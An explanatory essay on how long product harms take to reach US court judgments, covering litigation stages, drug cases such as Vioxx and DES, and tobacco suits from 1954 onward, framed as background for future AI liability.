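# How long harmful technologies take to reach a court judgment, and what that means for AI

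## How a harm becomes a court judgment

When a product injures someone in the United States, that person can sue the company that made it, and a judge or jury may eventually decide in public whether the company is legally responsible. The decision settles who pays. If the company loses, buyers, doctors, insurers and officials also learn that the product has hurt at least one person and that the evidence held up when the company's lawyers challenged it. Lawsuits over medicines, tobacco, opioids, cars and social media have gone through this process, and the first lawsuits over artificial intelligence are going through it now.

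Commentators disagree about whether courts will hold AI companies to account while regulators are slow to act. *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, an opinion article in Bloomberg Government, argues that these companies are not "off the hook" if regulation slows, because court rulings already expose them to product-liability claims. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, by Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2026), argues against relying on courts because they have left the main legal questions about AI open for years while an enormous industry grew.

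How long people wait for courts to reveal that a technology is dangerous, and how many dangers never reach a courtroom, both depend on what has to happen between the first sale and a published decision. This section describes the process in the United States, because most of the well-documented cases are American.

### Why somebody has to sue

A court can rule on a harmful product only after someone sues. Federal judges may decide only real disputes between parties. UMKC's *Constitutional Limitations on the Judicial Power*, a law school teaching page, recounts that when President Washington asked the Supreme Court for guidance on staying neutral in a war between England and France, Chief Justice Jay answered that the Court had no power to give it. Many state supreme courts do issue advisory opinions, but on points of law, not on whether a product such as a garden spray or a chatbot is safe.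 The person who sues, called the plaintiff, must also have standing, which means a connection to the matter and a harm from it.

The plaintiff also needs a legal theory, and most product cases use one or more of a few common ones. Negligence means that the maker took less care than a reasonable company would have. A product has a defective design when its design makes it unreasonably dangerous, even if the factory built it perfectly. Failure to warn means that the maker sold it without adequate instructions or warnings about its risks. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reproduces the last two definitions from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential 1998 summary of American injury law, along with another category for products that leave the factory flawed.

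Which theory of liability fits AI is unsettled. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that negligence should govern some AI harms and products liability others, with strict liability (responsibility without fault) or new legislation for the rest. Early plaintiffs in AI cases may therefore have to litigate which rule applies before a court considers the facts.

### From the first sale to a lawsuit

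The process begins at deployment, the date when a company first sells a product or opens it to the public. Injury can follow the same day, as when a car's brakes fail, or decades later. The time between exposure to a product and the appearance of injury is called latency, and during this time there is usually nothing to sue over.

Before a harm can become a legal dispute, a person must see it as an injury, hold somebody responsible for it, and ask them for a remedy. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) call these steps naming, blaming and claiming in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*. For example, shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. Their lung disease, asbestosis, became a basis for compensation only when they stopped taking it for granted. Felstiner and his co-authors argued that most potential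 disputes end at these early stages, where courts have no record of them. They acknowledged that this is hard to measure, because asking workers about their symptoms changes what they notice.

With many products, the suspected injury also occurs without the product, as heart attacks and depression do, so no single patient can see the connection. Someone has to compare large groups of people to find out whether the product can cause this kind of injury at all, which lawyers call general causation. The plaintiff must then show specific causation, meaning that the product caused this particular person's injury. A strong study can establish general causation and still leave specific causation in doubt.

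The next step is finding a lawyer. RAND researchers surveyed more than 17,000 American adults, identified the roughly 3,000 who had suffered a significant injury or illness in 2017, and followed up with them about two years later. According to Ellen Bublick's 2025 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, 26.1% of them blamed somebody else, 7.1% sought compensation and 2.1% sued. Lawyers turned away 53% of the people who wanted representation, more than double the rate thirty years before, usually because a suit would cost too much relative to the chance of winning.

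The 98% includes many Americans whose illness was nobody's fault, and Bublick thinks 2% of tens of millions of harms is a fairly large number. People also gave up less often when the harm was serious. Of those who had an extremely serious injury and blamed someone for it, 93% sought compensation. The more troubling finding for new technology is that people claimed most readily where claims were already routine, as with car crashes and medical treatment. A new kind of product has no such routine, and a lawyer asked to take the first case has no earlier verdicts to help estimate its value.

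### From the complaint to a published decision

A lawsuit starts when the plaintiff files a complaint with a court. Federal courts hear injury claims mainly when the two sides live in different states and more than $75,000 is at stake; most others go to state courts. Each state sets a deadline for suing, often two or three years in injury cases, and many start the count only when the person discovers the injury or should have discovered it. The public can see an accusation years before a court makes a finding, because anyone can usually read a filed federal complaint through PACER, the courts' online records system, according to the federal judiciary's guide to civil cases on the U.S. Courts website.

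The company's first response is often a motion to dismiss. It may argue that the court lacks authority over it, that the plaintiff lacks standing, or that the law offers no remedy even if everything in the complaint is true. The first ruling, meaning the first published decision in a line of cases, often comes from such a motion. It can matter a great deal to lawyers, but it comes before any court has tested whether the product hurts people.

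A claim that survives goes into pretrial discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Internal test results and worried emails come to light at this stage, though at first only the lawyers see them. Reporters have no right to attend depositions, the sworn interviews, and what the parties exchange is not part of the trial record. A judge may also keep the material secret with a protective order. Discovery can be slow. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, over copyright rather than injury, and by May 2026 Wilf-Townsend counted more than 1,300 entries on the court's list of filings, with no resolution near. After discovery either side can ask for summary judgment, which ends the case without a trial if no factual dispute needs one and the law clearly favours one side.

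Very few cases reach trial. Federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and 1,681 of them (0.4%) reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-4*. Many medicine cases fall under the table's category for health care and pharmaceutical injury claims between residents of different states. Courts closed 13,617 cases in that category, and one reached trial.

One district skews the overall share of cases that reached trial. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* attributes 148,428 of the closed cases to northern Florida, a pattern that fits a mass tort, a large group of injury claims against the same maker over the same product. Without that district, about 0.6% of closed cases reached trial. That is in line with the 0.5% to 0.7% of the four preceding years in the 2024 edition of U.S. Courts' *Table 4.10*, and far below the 4.3% of 1990 in the 2025 edition. These counts all exclude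 state courts, which hold many injury trials.

Most other cases end with a judge's order or a settlement, a private agreement in which the company typically pays and the plaintiff drops the claim. U.S. Courts warns that the public record often doesn't show that a case settled, and that the terms and evidence may also be unavailable. In a mass tort, one judge often handles the many similar suits before trial in a consolidated proceeding. The judge may then hold a bellwether trial, a test trial of one claim that both sides use to estimate what the others are worth. A few public verdicts can lead to settlements of thousands of claims that no jury hears.

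At trial, the plaintiff must persuade the jury that the company is more likely than not responsible, a much lower standard of proof than in criminal cases, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. For cases with jury trials completed in the year to September 2025, the median time from filing to the first day of trial was 37.0 months, according to U.S. Courts' *Table T-3*. The median was 18.6 months in the Eastern District of Virginia and 72.4 months in the Eastern District of New York.

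The loser can appeal. For federal civil appeals other than prisoners' petitions, the median time from the notice of appeal to the decision is 11.5 months, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A*. Including the wait for a jury, a claim that moves at an ordinary pace takes roughly four years from filing to a result that has survived an appeal, and longer if the appeal court orders a new trial.

Even then, people outside the case may learn little from the decision. A jury normally gives no reasons. Appeal judges do, but in the year to September 2025 they left 85.9% of their decisions on the merits unpublished (U.S. Courts, *Table B-12*). Many of these decisions are online, but *Is Unpublished Unequal?* (Brown, Ford and colleagues, 2022) points out that they do not bind later courts and usually contain only abbreviated reasoning. A reported judgment, which lawyers, officials and the public can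 find and read, gives outsiders the best warning.

### Where to start and stop the clock

The number of years a harm takes to reach court can depend largely on which start and end dates are chosen. Suppose a company starts selling a garden spray in 2005, and the first user falls ill in 2009. A careful study links the spray to the illness in 2014, and a patient sues in 2016. A judge refuses to dismiss the case in 2017, a jury finds the company liable in 2019, and the company loses its appeal in 2020.

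| Years from | to filing (2016) | to first ruling (2017) | to first liability finding (2019) | to final judgment (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment (2005) | 11 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| First injury (2009) | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| First credible evidence (2014) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

How long the spray took to reach a judgment depends on which stage of the case is counted. The company's lawyer can say that a court was ruling on it within three years of the first credible evidence, while the patient's lawyer can say that justice took fifteen, and both have their dates right. Even the last two columns measure different things. The first liability finding is the first verdict or decision that the maker is legally responsible, and a final judgment is a result that has survived an appeal or can no longer be appealed.

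Deployment is the most useful starting point for a question about warnings, because the public's exposure begins then and outsiders can usually establish the date. The first injury is often clear only in hindsight, and experts can argue for years over which evidence was the first to be credible. The lag is therefore the time from deployment to a court event, and it means very little unless that event is named. It is a poor measure of how quickly judges work, because it includes the time before anybody sues. In the garden spray case, eleven of the fifteen years passed before the lawsuit began, and the courts took the other four.

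### Judgments as alarms, and their absence as an all-clear

One way people draw warnings from the courts is to treat a judgment as an alarm. Juries in California and New Mexico returned major verdicts against Meta and Google in 2026 over harms from social media, and Wilf-Townsend expects that those cases could influence thousands of similar claims. A verdict can be a false alarm, since one jury decides one case on a more-likely-than-not standard and an appeal court may reverse it. The more common problem is that the warning comes late, after people have already used the product without it.

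The other inference is that a product is probably safe because nobody has won a case against it. An insurer pricing a policy or a legislator deciding whether a bill is urgent can reason this way without noticing. This inference is much weaker than the first, because a dangerous product can also go a long time without losing a case. A win for the company does not show that the product is safe either. A judge who dismisses a case for lack of standing has decided nothing about the product, and cigarette makers kept beating plaintiffs for four decades. How much the absence of a judgment should reassure anyone depends on how long it took for courts to rule against comparable products, which can be estimated.

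An official who searched the court records in 2015 would have found no complaint or ruling about the garden spray, although it had been on sale for ten years and the study linking it to the illness had been published a year earlier.

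## Why drug harms take years to prove

Medicines are useful for measuring how long a product can hurt people before anyone proves it, because their records are unusually complete. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each new drug on a known date, after trials in people, and then collects reports of side effects. Few other products get this much scrutiny, yet regulators still tend to need several years to identify a serious harm, and courts have often needed longer.

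### What the trials miss

Most pivotal trials, the studies on which the FDA bases an approval, involve fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less, according to Yale research described in KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions*. Trials of that size are too small to catch rare injuries. If a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 5,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about an 82% chance of producing no cases. Six months is also too short to catch injuries that take years to appear. *The Data Gap* (Cecot 2020), a law review article about toxic exposures, cites average latencies of eighteen years for asbestos and twenty-five for arsenic.

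Once a drug is on sale, many more people take it and rare injuries start to happen, but someone has to report them. Reporting to the FDA is mostly voluntary, and KFF Health News has covered critics' complaints of incomplete and late information in the system. Doctors may not know how to report, may have a conflict of interest, or may forget, according to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016).

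### How long regulators take

The same three Oxford researchers looked for every prescription medicine that a regulator or manufacturer anywhere in the world had withdrawn because of adverse reactions. They found 462, nearly all withdrawn between 1953 and 2013, and searched the medical literature for the earliest report of the reaction that led to each withdrawal. The median time from that report to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and the middle half of cases took between one and fifteen years.

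| Study | Interval | Median (years) | Middle half (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onakpoya and colleagues, all 462 medicines | Launch to first reported reaction | 8 | 2–20 |
| | First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 | 1–15 |
| | Launch to first withdrawal | 18 | 6–34 |
| Onakpoya and colleagues, launched after 1960 | Launch to first reported reaction | 4 | 1–10 |
| | First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 3 | 0–8 |
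| | Launch to first withdrawal | 10 | 3–19 |
| Downing and colleagues, 222 drugs approved 2001–2010 | Approval to first safety action | 4.2 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Mooghali and colleagues, 52 cancer drugs approved 2011–2020 | Approval to first safety action | 2.2 | 1.3–3.8 |

(The medians for the separate stages don't add up to the median for the whole, because a drug that was slow at one stage may have been quick at the other.)

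Part of the apparent speedup in withdrawing newer drugs comes from how the sample was chosen. A drug launched in 2005 could be included only if it was withdrawn within about eight years, so the slowest recent cases are missing. Drugs whose side effects reached the medical literature sooner were not withdrawn any sooner after that first report.

Withdrawals are rare, and most drugs with a newly discovered danger stay on sale with a stronger warning. *How safe are new drugs?* found that companies or regulators withdrew 22 of the 528 new drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009. In a 2017 study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues at Yale therefore counted warnings as well as withdrawals. They followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and until February 2017 they recorded every withdrawal, new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and FDA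 safety communication. Medical Xpress (2017) reports 123 such actions, only three of them withdrawals. They affected 71 drugs, or 32%, and the median time to a drug's first safety action was 4.2 years.

This design measures the delay better because it starts from every approved drug instead of only the ones that failed. It still misses discoveries made after the follow-up ended, which are not negligible. An older study, summarised in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, estimated that a drug had a 20% chance of acquiring a boxed warning or leaving the market over 25 years. It found that only half of the new boxed warnings came in the first seven years.

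The most recent figures come from Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. They studied 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, on preliminary evidence of benefit, and found a safety action for 36 of them, at a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were additions to the ordinary warnings on the label, which Downing's team did not count, so the shorter median does not show that the FDA has become twice as fast. Only six drugs gained a boxed warning. Harms were more likely to come to light when drug makers were required to look for them. Of the 13 drugs whose makers had to include safety analyses in the studies they owed the FDA after approval, 12 had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39.

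Regulators can also act on weak evidence. In 71% of the withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, the best evidence available was case reports, which describe individual patients. A plaintiff with only case reports would usually lose in an American court.

### Persuading a judge

An injured patient has to prove both that the drug can cause the injury (general causation) and that it caused theirs (specific causation), which requires expert witnesses. In 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that an expert's scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. In 1997 it confirmed that judges have wide discretion to exclude an expert whose opinion goes too far beyond the data, and in 1999 it extended the check to all expert testimony. Most states have similar rules. If the judge excludes the plaintiff's only expert on causation,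 the case normally ends.

Natalia Brown (2026), in *Aerotoxic Syndrome and the Future of Toxic Tort Law*, argues that these rules work badly for newly suspected illnesses. Brown's example is aerotoxic syndrome, the neurological and breathing problems that aircrew blame on contaminated cabin air. No major regulator recognises the diagnosis. Good population studies of such an illness are among the last evidence to arrive, and some courts treat their absence as a failure of proof, so the claim fails before anyone knows whether it was right. Brown accepts that false positives are also a danger, and wants judges to weigh toxicology, clinical observation and exposure records together where population studies don't exist.

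Some courts go further and ask for studies showing that the product at least doubles the risk. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people have a heart attack without the drug and 20 in 1,000 have one with it. The drug then accounts for 10 of the 20, so there is a 50% chance that it caused any one patient's heart attack. If RR is the relative risk (the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it), the share of users' injuries caused by the drug is roughly (RR − 1)/RR. With a relative risk of 1.5, that share is one third. A widely used drug with that relative risk could injure thousands of people, and they would all lose their cases under this rule.

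The studies are expensive, and nobody has a strong reason to pay for them. Cecot points out that reliable ones typically cost millions, and that once one plaintiff has paid, all the others can use the result for free. In one unusual case, the defendant paid. DuPont had used the chemical C-8 to make Teflon since the 1950s, and when West Virginia residents sued over their drinking water in 2001, no population study had linked it to any disease. Most courts would have thrown the case out, but a state judge allowed the residents to sue as a group. DuPont agreed to fund a $20 million study, and the researchers linked C-8 to six diseases.

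### Vioxx, from approval to settlement

The FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's arthritis painkiller, on 20 May 1999. Ten months later Merck received the first results of VIGOR, a trial that compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. According to *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Carol A. Ernst* (2009), a decision by Texas's Fourteenth Court of Appeals, 20 of the 4,000 patients on Vioxx had suffered a thromboembolic event (one involving a blood clot, as many heart attacks do) after nine months, compared with 4 of the 4,000 on naproxen. With only 500 patients on each drug, the same rates would have produced two or three events on Vioxx and one or none on naproxen, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

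Merck attributed the VIGOR findings to naproxen protecting the heart. Two trials in Alzheimer's patients seemed to support this, because patients on Vioxx had fewer cardiovascular events than patients on a placebo. But in September 2001 the FDA warned Merck that its promotion minimised the VIGOR findings and that no adequate studies supported the naproxen theory. Patients had started suing by about then. Troutman's *Federal Court in New Jersey Dismisses Vioxx Securities Litigation With Prejudice* (2007), a law firm's summary of a later ruling, mentions product-liability cases among the public signs of trouble.

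The question stayed open until September 2004. That month, the safety board of another trial, which was testing whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps, told Merck that patients on the drug were having significantly more cardiovascular events than patients on a placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx a week later, on 30 September, five years and four months after approval. By the end of December, Merck knew of about 575 lawsuits, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Recall Takes Toll on Merck Earnings*. Eventually 47,000 people had claims.

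Carol Ernst's lawsuit was the first over Vioxx to reach a jury. Her husband Bob had died in May 2001, aged 59, after taking the drug for nearly eight months for tendinitis in his hands. In August 2005 the jury awarded her $253 million, which a state cap reduced to $26.1 million. This first finding of liability came six years and three months after Vioxx went on sale and almost eleven months after it left the market, when the drug was already known to be dangerous.

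The Texas appeals court reversed the verdict in May 2008, then replaced its opinion in June 2009 with one that reached the same result. The judges accepted that Vioxx, at a certain dose and duration, was associated with more clots, according to Legal Newsline's *Lawyer vows to appeal $26 million Vioxx reversal*. But Ernst lost on specific causation, because she argued that a clot had killed her husband and the autopsy attributed his death to an irregular heartbeat brought on by diseased arteries. The family of Leonel Garza, who died at 71 after taking Vioxx for 25 days, won $32 million from a jury but lost on general causation. The Texas Supreme Court found in 2011 that their evidence did not meet the state's standard of reliability, according to Midpage's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Garza* (2011).

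A commentator in JURIST's *Much Pain, Much Gain* (2006) thought the early cases were weak because the plaintiffs had taken Vioxx too briefly, and expected stronger ones to follow. By May 2008 juries had decided for Merck 12 times and for plaintiffs five times, according to Pink Sheet's *Vioxx verdict tossed*. Merck had agreed in November 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle nearly all the eligible American claims, though the verdicts alone would have suggested that Vioxx was fairly safe.

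### When the deadline starts

In states with a discovery rule, the deadline for suing runs from discovery of the injury, so news that a drug is dangerous can start the filing period, and lawyers can argue for years over when that happened. Investors who sued Merck over Vioxx had two years to file and did so on 6 November 2003. A federal judge ruled that they were too late, because by 9 October 2001 the New York Times had reported a Merck executive's admission that Vioxx might raise the risk of heart attack. An appeals court disagreed. The Supreme Court settled the matter in 2010. Gordon Rees' *U.S. Supreme Court Holds That the Time for Filing a Securities Fraud* explains that the two years began only when investors discovered, or with reasonable diligence would have discovered, the facts of the violation. That case concerned share prices and fell under a federal statute, but injured patients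 suing under state law face much the same argument.

Without a discovery rule, a person can lose the right to sue before falling ill. This happened to some of the women harmed by diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that American doctors prescribed from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. The pregnant women who took it mostly seemed fine. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston described eight women aged 15 to 22 with a rare vaginal cancer. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during pregnancy, while none of the mothers of 32 comparison women had. That year the FDA advised doctors to stop prescribing DES to pregnant women, about 24 years after approving that use.

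The daughters had never been prescribed DES themselves, and often nobody could tell which of its many manufacturers had made the pills their mothers took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let plaintiffs recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. Until 1986, New York's time limit for suing ran from exposure. That year, legislators changed it to run from discovery for such injuries and reopened expired DES claims for one year.

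The harm from DES was relatively easy to detect because the cancer it caused was so rare in young women that eight patients were enough to raise the alarm. If the drug had slightly increased the risk of a common cancer, researchers might have taken much longer to find the link, as they did with Vioxx and heart attacks, or might never have found it.

### Hair relaxers

Lawyers moved much faster over hair relaxers. On 17 October 2022 a cancer journal published a study of 33,947 American women, 378 of whom had developed uterine cancer over an average of 10.9 years. Women who had used straightening products in the year before enrolling developed the cancer at 1.8 times the rate of women who had not, and those who had used them more than four times that year did so at 2.55 times the rate. The first lawsuits followed within a week or two, according to *Mass Tortogenesis*, a post on Schachtman Law,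 a blog very critical of mass torts. By December a marketing company was offering to sign up claimants for law firms for as little as $65 each.

Schachtman Law objects that the marketing called a single study "proof", although the paper recommended more research and had recorded relaxer use for only the year before enrolment. The estimate for any use is indeed quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.12 to 2.88. By the doubling arithmetic, a relative risk of 1.8 would make relaxers responsible for about 44% of the cancers among users, and a relative risk of 2.55 would make them responsible for about 61% among frequent users. A court that strictly required a doubled risk would therefore reject an occasional user's claim but allow a frequent user's to continue.

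The lawsuit was filed days after the study was published, but decades after hair relaxers went on sale. The study took up nineteen of those years, since the researchers began recruiting in 2003.

### What the lawsuits brought out

Even a slow lawsuit may be worthwhile if it uncovers hidden evidence. *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks* (Kesselheim and Avorn, 2007) argues this using eight drugs. Litigation over the cholesterol drug Baycol revealed that its manufacturer, Bayer, had received reports as early as 1999 suggesting ten times the risk of severe muscle damage seen with similar drugs, and had not processed them all. A Bayer official wrote of bad news for the FDA that "if we don't have it, we can't give it to them". New York's attorney general sued the maker of the antidepressant Paxil and got it to release trial data on suicide risk in adolescents. A subpoena revealed that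 the published article on the VIGOR trial of Vioxx had left out some heart attacks. That discovery helped persuade a New Jersey judge to set aside a verdict for Merck, the drug's maker, and in 2007 a new jury awarded the plaintiff, Frederick Humeston, and his wife $20 million (UCSF Industry Documents Library, *Vioxx Litigation Documents*).

John Calfee (2008), an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, told a House committee that such benefits were largely imaginary. He cited Anita Bernstein, a law professor who broadly favoured drug lawsuits but had concluded that the Vioxx litigation did little or nothing to improve knowledge of the drug. He also thought that fear of lawsuits leads companies to put so many warnings on labels that doctors avoid useful medicines. He argued that FDA approval should block most failure-to-warn suits, a position the Supreme Court rejected for brand-name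 drugs the following year.

Calfee and Bernstein seem to be right on the medical question about Vioxx. Merck's own trials showed the heart risk, and the drug was off the market before any jury heard a case. The lawsuits added an account of how Merck had presented the results. Lawsuits over Baycol and Paxil produced information about the danger itself, and on those drugs Kesselheim and Avorn have the stronger argument. We can't tell from their eight drugs how often this happens, though, because they chose cases in which the lawsuits had been prominent.

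The two sides disagree most sharply about Paxil. Kesselheim and Avorn count the disclosure and the FDA warning that followed as a gain. Calfee points to studies in which antidepressant prescriptions for young people fell after the warnings and youth suicides rose. Many of those studies compare trends over time, so something else may have changed too. Still, the studies are a reason not to assume that every warning a lawsuit helps produce does good.

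### When the alarm is false

Sometimes there is no harm to find. Bendectin was a popular pill for morning sickness until lawsuits blamed it for birth defects, and its maker stopped selling it in 1983. Kesselheim and Avorn themselves say that it was probably safe and that the science behind the suits was flawed. *Daubert* was one of these suits. Researchers had studied Bendectin unusually thoroughly, and Brown cites the criticism that judges came to expect as much evidence about products that hardly anyone had studied. The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

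Bendectin's maker won most of its trials, so silicone breast implants are a better example of verdicts that misled people. The implants went on sale in the 1960s. In 1984 a federal jury in San Francisco found against Dow Corning, the leading manufacturer, in a suit by a woman who blamed leaking silicone for her chronic illness. In December 1991 another San Francisco jury awarded $7.3 million to Mariann Hopkins, who blamed her implants for a connective tissue disease. Within months the FDA restricted silicone implants mostly to reconstructive surgery. The manufacturers agreed to a $4.25 billion settlement in 1994, but it collapsed because so many women made claims, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

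Large studies came after the verdicts. In June 1994 Mayo Clinic researchers reported that 749 women with implants had no more connective tissue disease than similar women without them. In 1999 an Institute of Medicine committee found no good evidence that silicone caused such illnesses, but it did find that ruptures and painful hardening around the implants were common. The FDA let silicone implants back on the general market in 2006. Regulators have since linked some implants, mostly those with a textured surface, to a rare lymphoma that neither San Francisco jury had considered.

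## Why tobacco plaintiffs lost for four decades

Juries found against a silicone breast implant manufacturer before anyone had done the large studies, but with cigarettes the studies came first. Smokers began suing in 1954, soon after news about lung cancer reached the general press. For more than forty years, the companies paid none of them for an illness caused by ordinary cigarettes, and the public had to get its warning from somewhere other than the courts.

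### What people knew before they sued

Frank Lartigue of New Orleans, whose widow later sued over his death, began smoking cigarettes in 1899, at age nine, when few Americans smoked them. Adults smoked an average of 49 cigarettes in 1900, according to *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (2021), a study of tobacco and opioid lawsuits by the Stanford law professors Engstrom and Rabin. By 1955 the average was more than 3,500 a year, or about half a pack a day.

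Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, so lung cancer deaths rose later than cigarette sales. In 1928 two researchers in Massachusetts, Herbert Lombard and Carl Doering, reported a 27% difference in heavy smoking between cancer patients and a comparison group. They suggested that smoking had some relation to cancer, but hardly anyone outside medicine noticed. In the early 1950s popular magazines and newspapers reported newer studies linking smoking to lung cancer, and cigarette consumption fell in 1953 and 1954.

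The companies responded on 4 January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. They promised to fund research and cooperate with public health officials, and consumption soon recovered. On 10 March, Ira Lowe, a factory worker with lung cancer, filed the first smoker's injury suit, against R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, in St. Louis. The suit was later dropped.

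In 1964 the Surgeon General, the federal government's leading public health official, published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer. Cigarette consumption per adult peaked around that time and then began a long decline. No court held a cigarette maker liable until 1988, 24 years after the report.

### How many sued

Nobody knows exactly how many smokers sued in those decades. Rabin estimated 275 to 350 suits by the early 1990s, based on interviews with lawyers who worked on the cases. Engstrom and Rabin cite other writers who put the total at more than 700 or at 813. In a confidential 1980 memo, R.J. Reynolds counted 127 up to June of that year.

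Different end dates explain part of the disagreement, because the suits came in bursts. *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation* (Levin 1987), a journalist's account, reports that nearly 150 suits ended in the 1950s and 1960s and that nearly 150 more were pending in May 1987, most of them filed within the previous three years.

The counts of trials differ less than the counts of suits. R.J. Reynolds knew of eight trials by 1980, and the Los Angeles Times counted 21 by December 1996. Between 3% and 8% of suits reached trial, depending on which total of suits is right. By R.J. Reynolds' figures, about five people a year sued between 1954 and 1980, although lung cancer killed 41,000 Americans in 1962 alone.

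### How the companies won

The companies had a strong reason to fight even the weakest claim, because with so many people ill, one defeat could bring thousands of lawsuits. R.J. Reynolds staff wrote in the 1980 memo that the industry could not afford to pay all those people even a small sum. In another memo, industry leaders told their lawyers to "refuse to settle any case for any amount". In most injury cases, a company settles once fighting would cost more than paying, and a plaintiff's lawyer who works for a share of the winnings depends on that. Against a tobacco company, such a lawyer earned nothing without winning at trial and on every appeal.

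Suing a tobacco company was expensive. A plaintiff needed experts on the diagnosis, the causes of cancer and advertising, and most of the early plaintiffs' lawyers worked alone. The companies' lawyers raised the cost by questioning everyone they could find. They questioned Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker with lung cancer, for four days, and asked whether she bit her fingernails. They questioned one of her experts for twelve days. Paraphrasing General Patton, a tobacco lawyer said the companies won "by making that other son-of-a-bitch spend all of his" money. *A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation* (Rabin, 1992) attributes the industry's success in both the 1950s and the 1980s to driving up plaintiffs' costs and refusing to settle.

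The long interviews also gave the companies material for blaming the smoker. One woman dropped her suits after company lawyers spent days asking about her infertility and her adopted son's suicide. At trial, the companies argued that smokers had known the risks and chosen to smoke. Jurors could find this persuasive because people had called cigarettes "coffin nails" for years, and by 1987 some 35 million Americans had quit since the Surgeon General's report, most without clinical help. Plaintiffs' lawyers replied that nicotine dependence weakens a smoker's will without making it impossible to quit. Under the older rules, a plaintiff who was partly at fault could receive no damages. By 1987 many states let juries divide the blame, but the companies kept winning.

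The tobacco companies told jurors that smokers knew the danger, but they also denied that smoking was dangerous. In 1987 they still maintained that nobody had proved that smoking caused any disease. Levin reports that Richard Daynard, a law professor who supported the plaintiffs, called this combination a "heads-I-win, tails-you-lose defense". Because the companies denied causation, each plaintiff had to prove it from scratch against the company's well-qualified experts.

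The companies also obtained protective orders in almost every case, which stopped plaintiffs' lawyers from sharing internal documents with one another. Each new plaintiff therefore paid to find the same evidence again. In 1970 a federal judge in Michigan complained that such an order had "effectively throttled" cooperation among the plaintiffs' lawyers, while the company's lawyers consulted whomever they liked. Courts continued to allow such secrecy in later litigation, including the opioid cases.

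### False reassurance from the first rulings

The first published ruling, according to the case database Counsel Stack, was a pretrial decision on 2 August 1955 in Otto Pritchard's suit against Liggett & Myers, the maker of Chesterfield. Other early rulings had little to do with whether cigarettes were safe. Eva Cooper sued R.J. Reynolds in June 1954 over her husband's death, claiming that he had relied on advertisements in which 20,000 doctors called Camels healthful. In *Eva Cooper, Administratrix v. R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* (1958), the First Circuit upheld judgment for the company because executives swore that it had never run such an advertisement, and she offered nothing to contradict them.

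Pritchard's case got further. He had smoked Chesterfields from 1921 until surgeons removed his right lung in 1953. Five doctors testified that smoking had caused his cancer, but the trial judge directed the jury to find for the company. The Third Circuit ordered a new trial in *Pritchard v. Liggett & Myers Tobacco Company* (1961). It pointed to evidence that Liggett had known or should have known of the danger, and to advertisements claiming that Chesterfields did not harm the "nose, throat, and accessory organs".

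Judge Goodrich agreed to the new trial only because of the advertising. Without the promises in the ads, he thought, a cigarette maker was no more liable than someone who sold whiskey to a heavy drinker or butter to a customer on a nonfat diet. The next jury found that smoking had helped cause Pritchard's cancer, but that Liggett had not been negligent and Pritchard had assumed the risk. In *Pritchard v. Liggett & Myers Tobacco Company* (1966), the Third Circuit told the trial court to accept the finding on causation and hold a third trial on the other issues. Pritchard had died by then, and his side dropped the case before the third trial began.

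Edwin Green, who had smoked Lucky Strikes since he was about 16, sued American Tobacco in December 1957 and died two months later. The jury found that the cigarettes had helped cause his fatal cancer. It also found that the company could not have known of the danger by February 1956, when his doctor discovered the disease, so the company won. The Fifth Circuit upheld the result in *Green v. American Tobacco Company* (1962). The judges grouped cigarettes with eggs, milk and butter as products that people had long thought wholesome until research convinced many of them otherwise.

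The Florida Supreme Court then advised the Fifth Circuit that under Florida law it made no difference whether the company could have known of the danger. In *Green v. American Tobacco Company* (1963), the Fifth Circuit therefore ordered a second trial on whether cigarettes were "reasonably fit and wholesome". *Mary Green and Edwin Green, Jr. v. American Tobacco Company* (1968) records that the judge told the new jurors an earlier jury had already settled the cause of Green's death, and asked them instead whether cigarettes were fit for the general public. They found for the company. A panel of appeal judges reversed that verdict in 1968, but the full court restored it in *Green v. the American Tobacco Company* (1969), more than eleven years after Green sued. An expert had testified that one smoker in nine or ten develops lung cancer, and Judge Coleman, who dissented, compared smoking to Russian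 roulette with one bullet in ten chambers.

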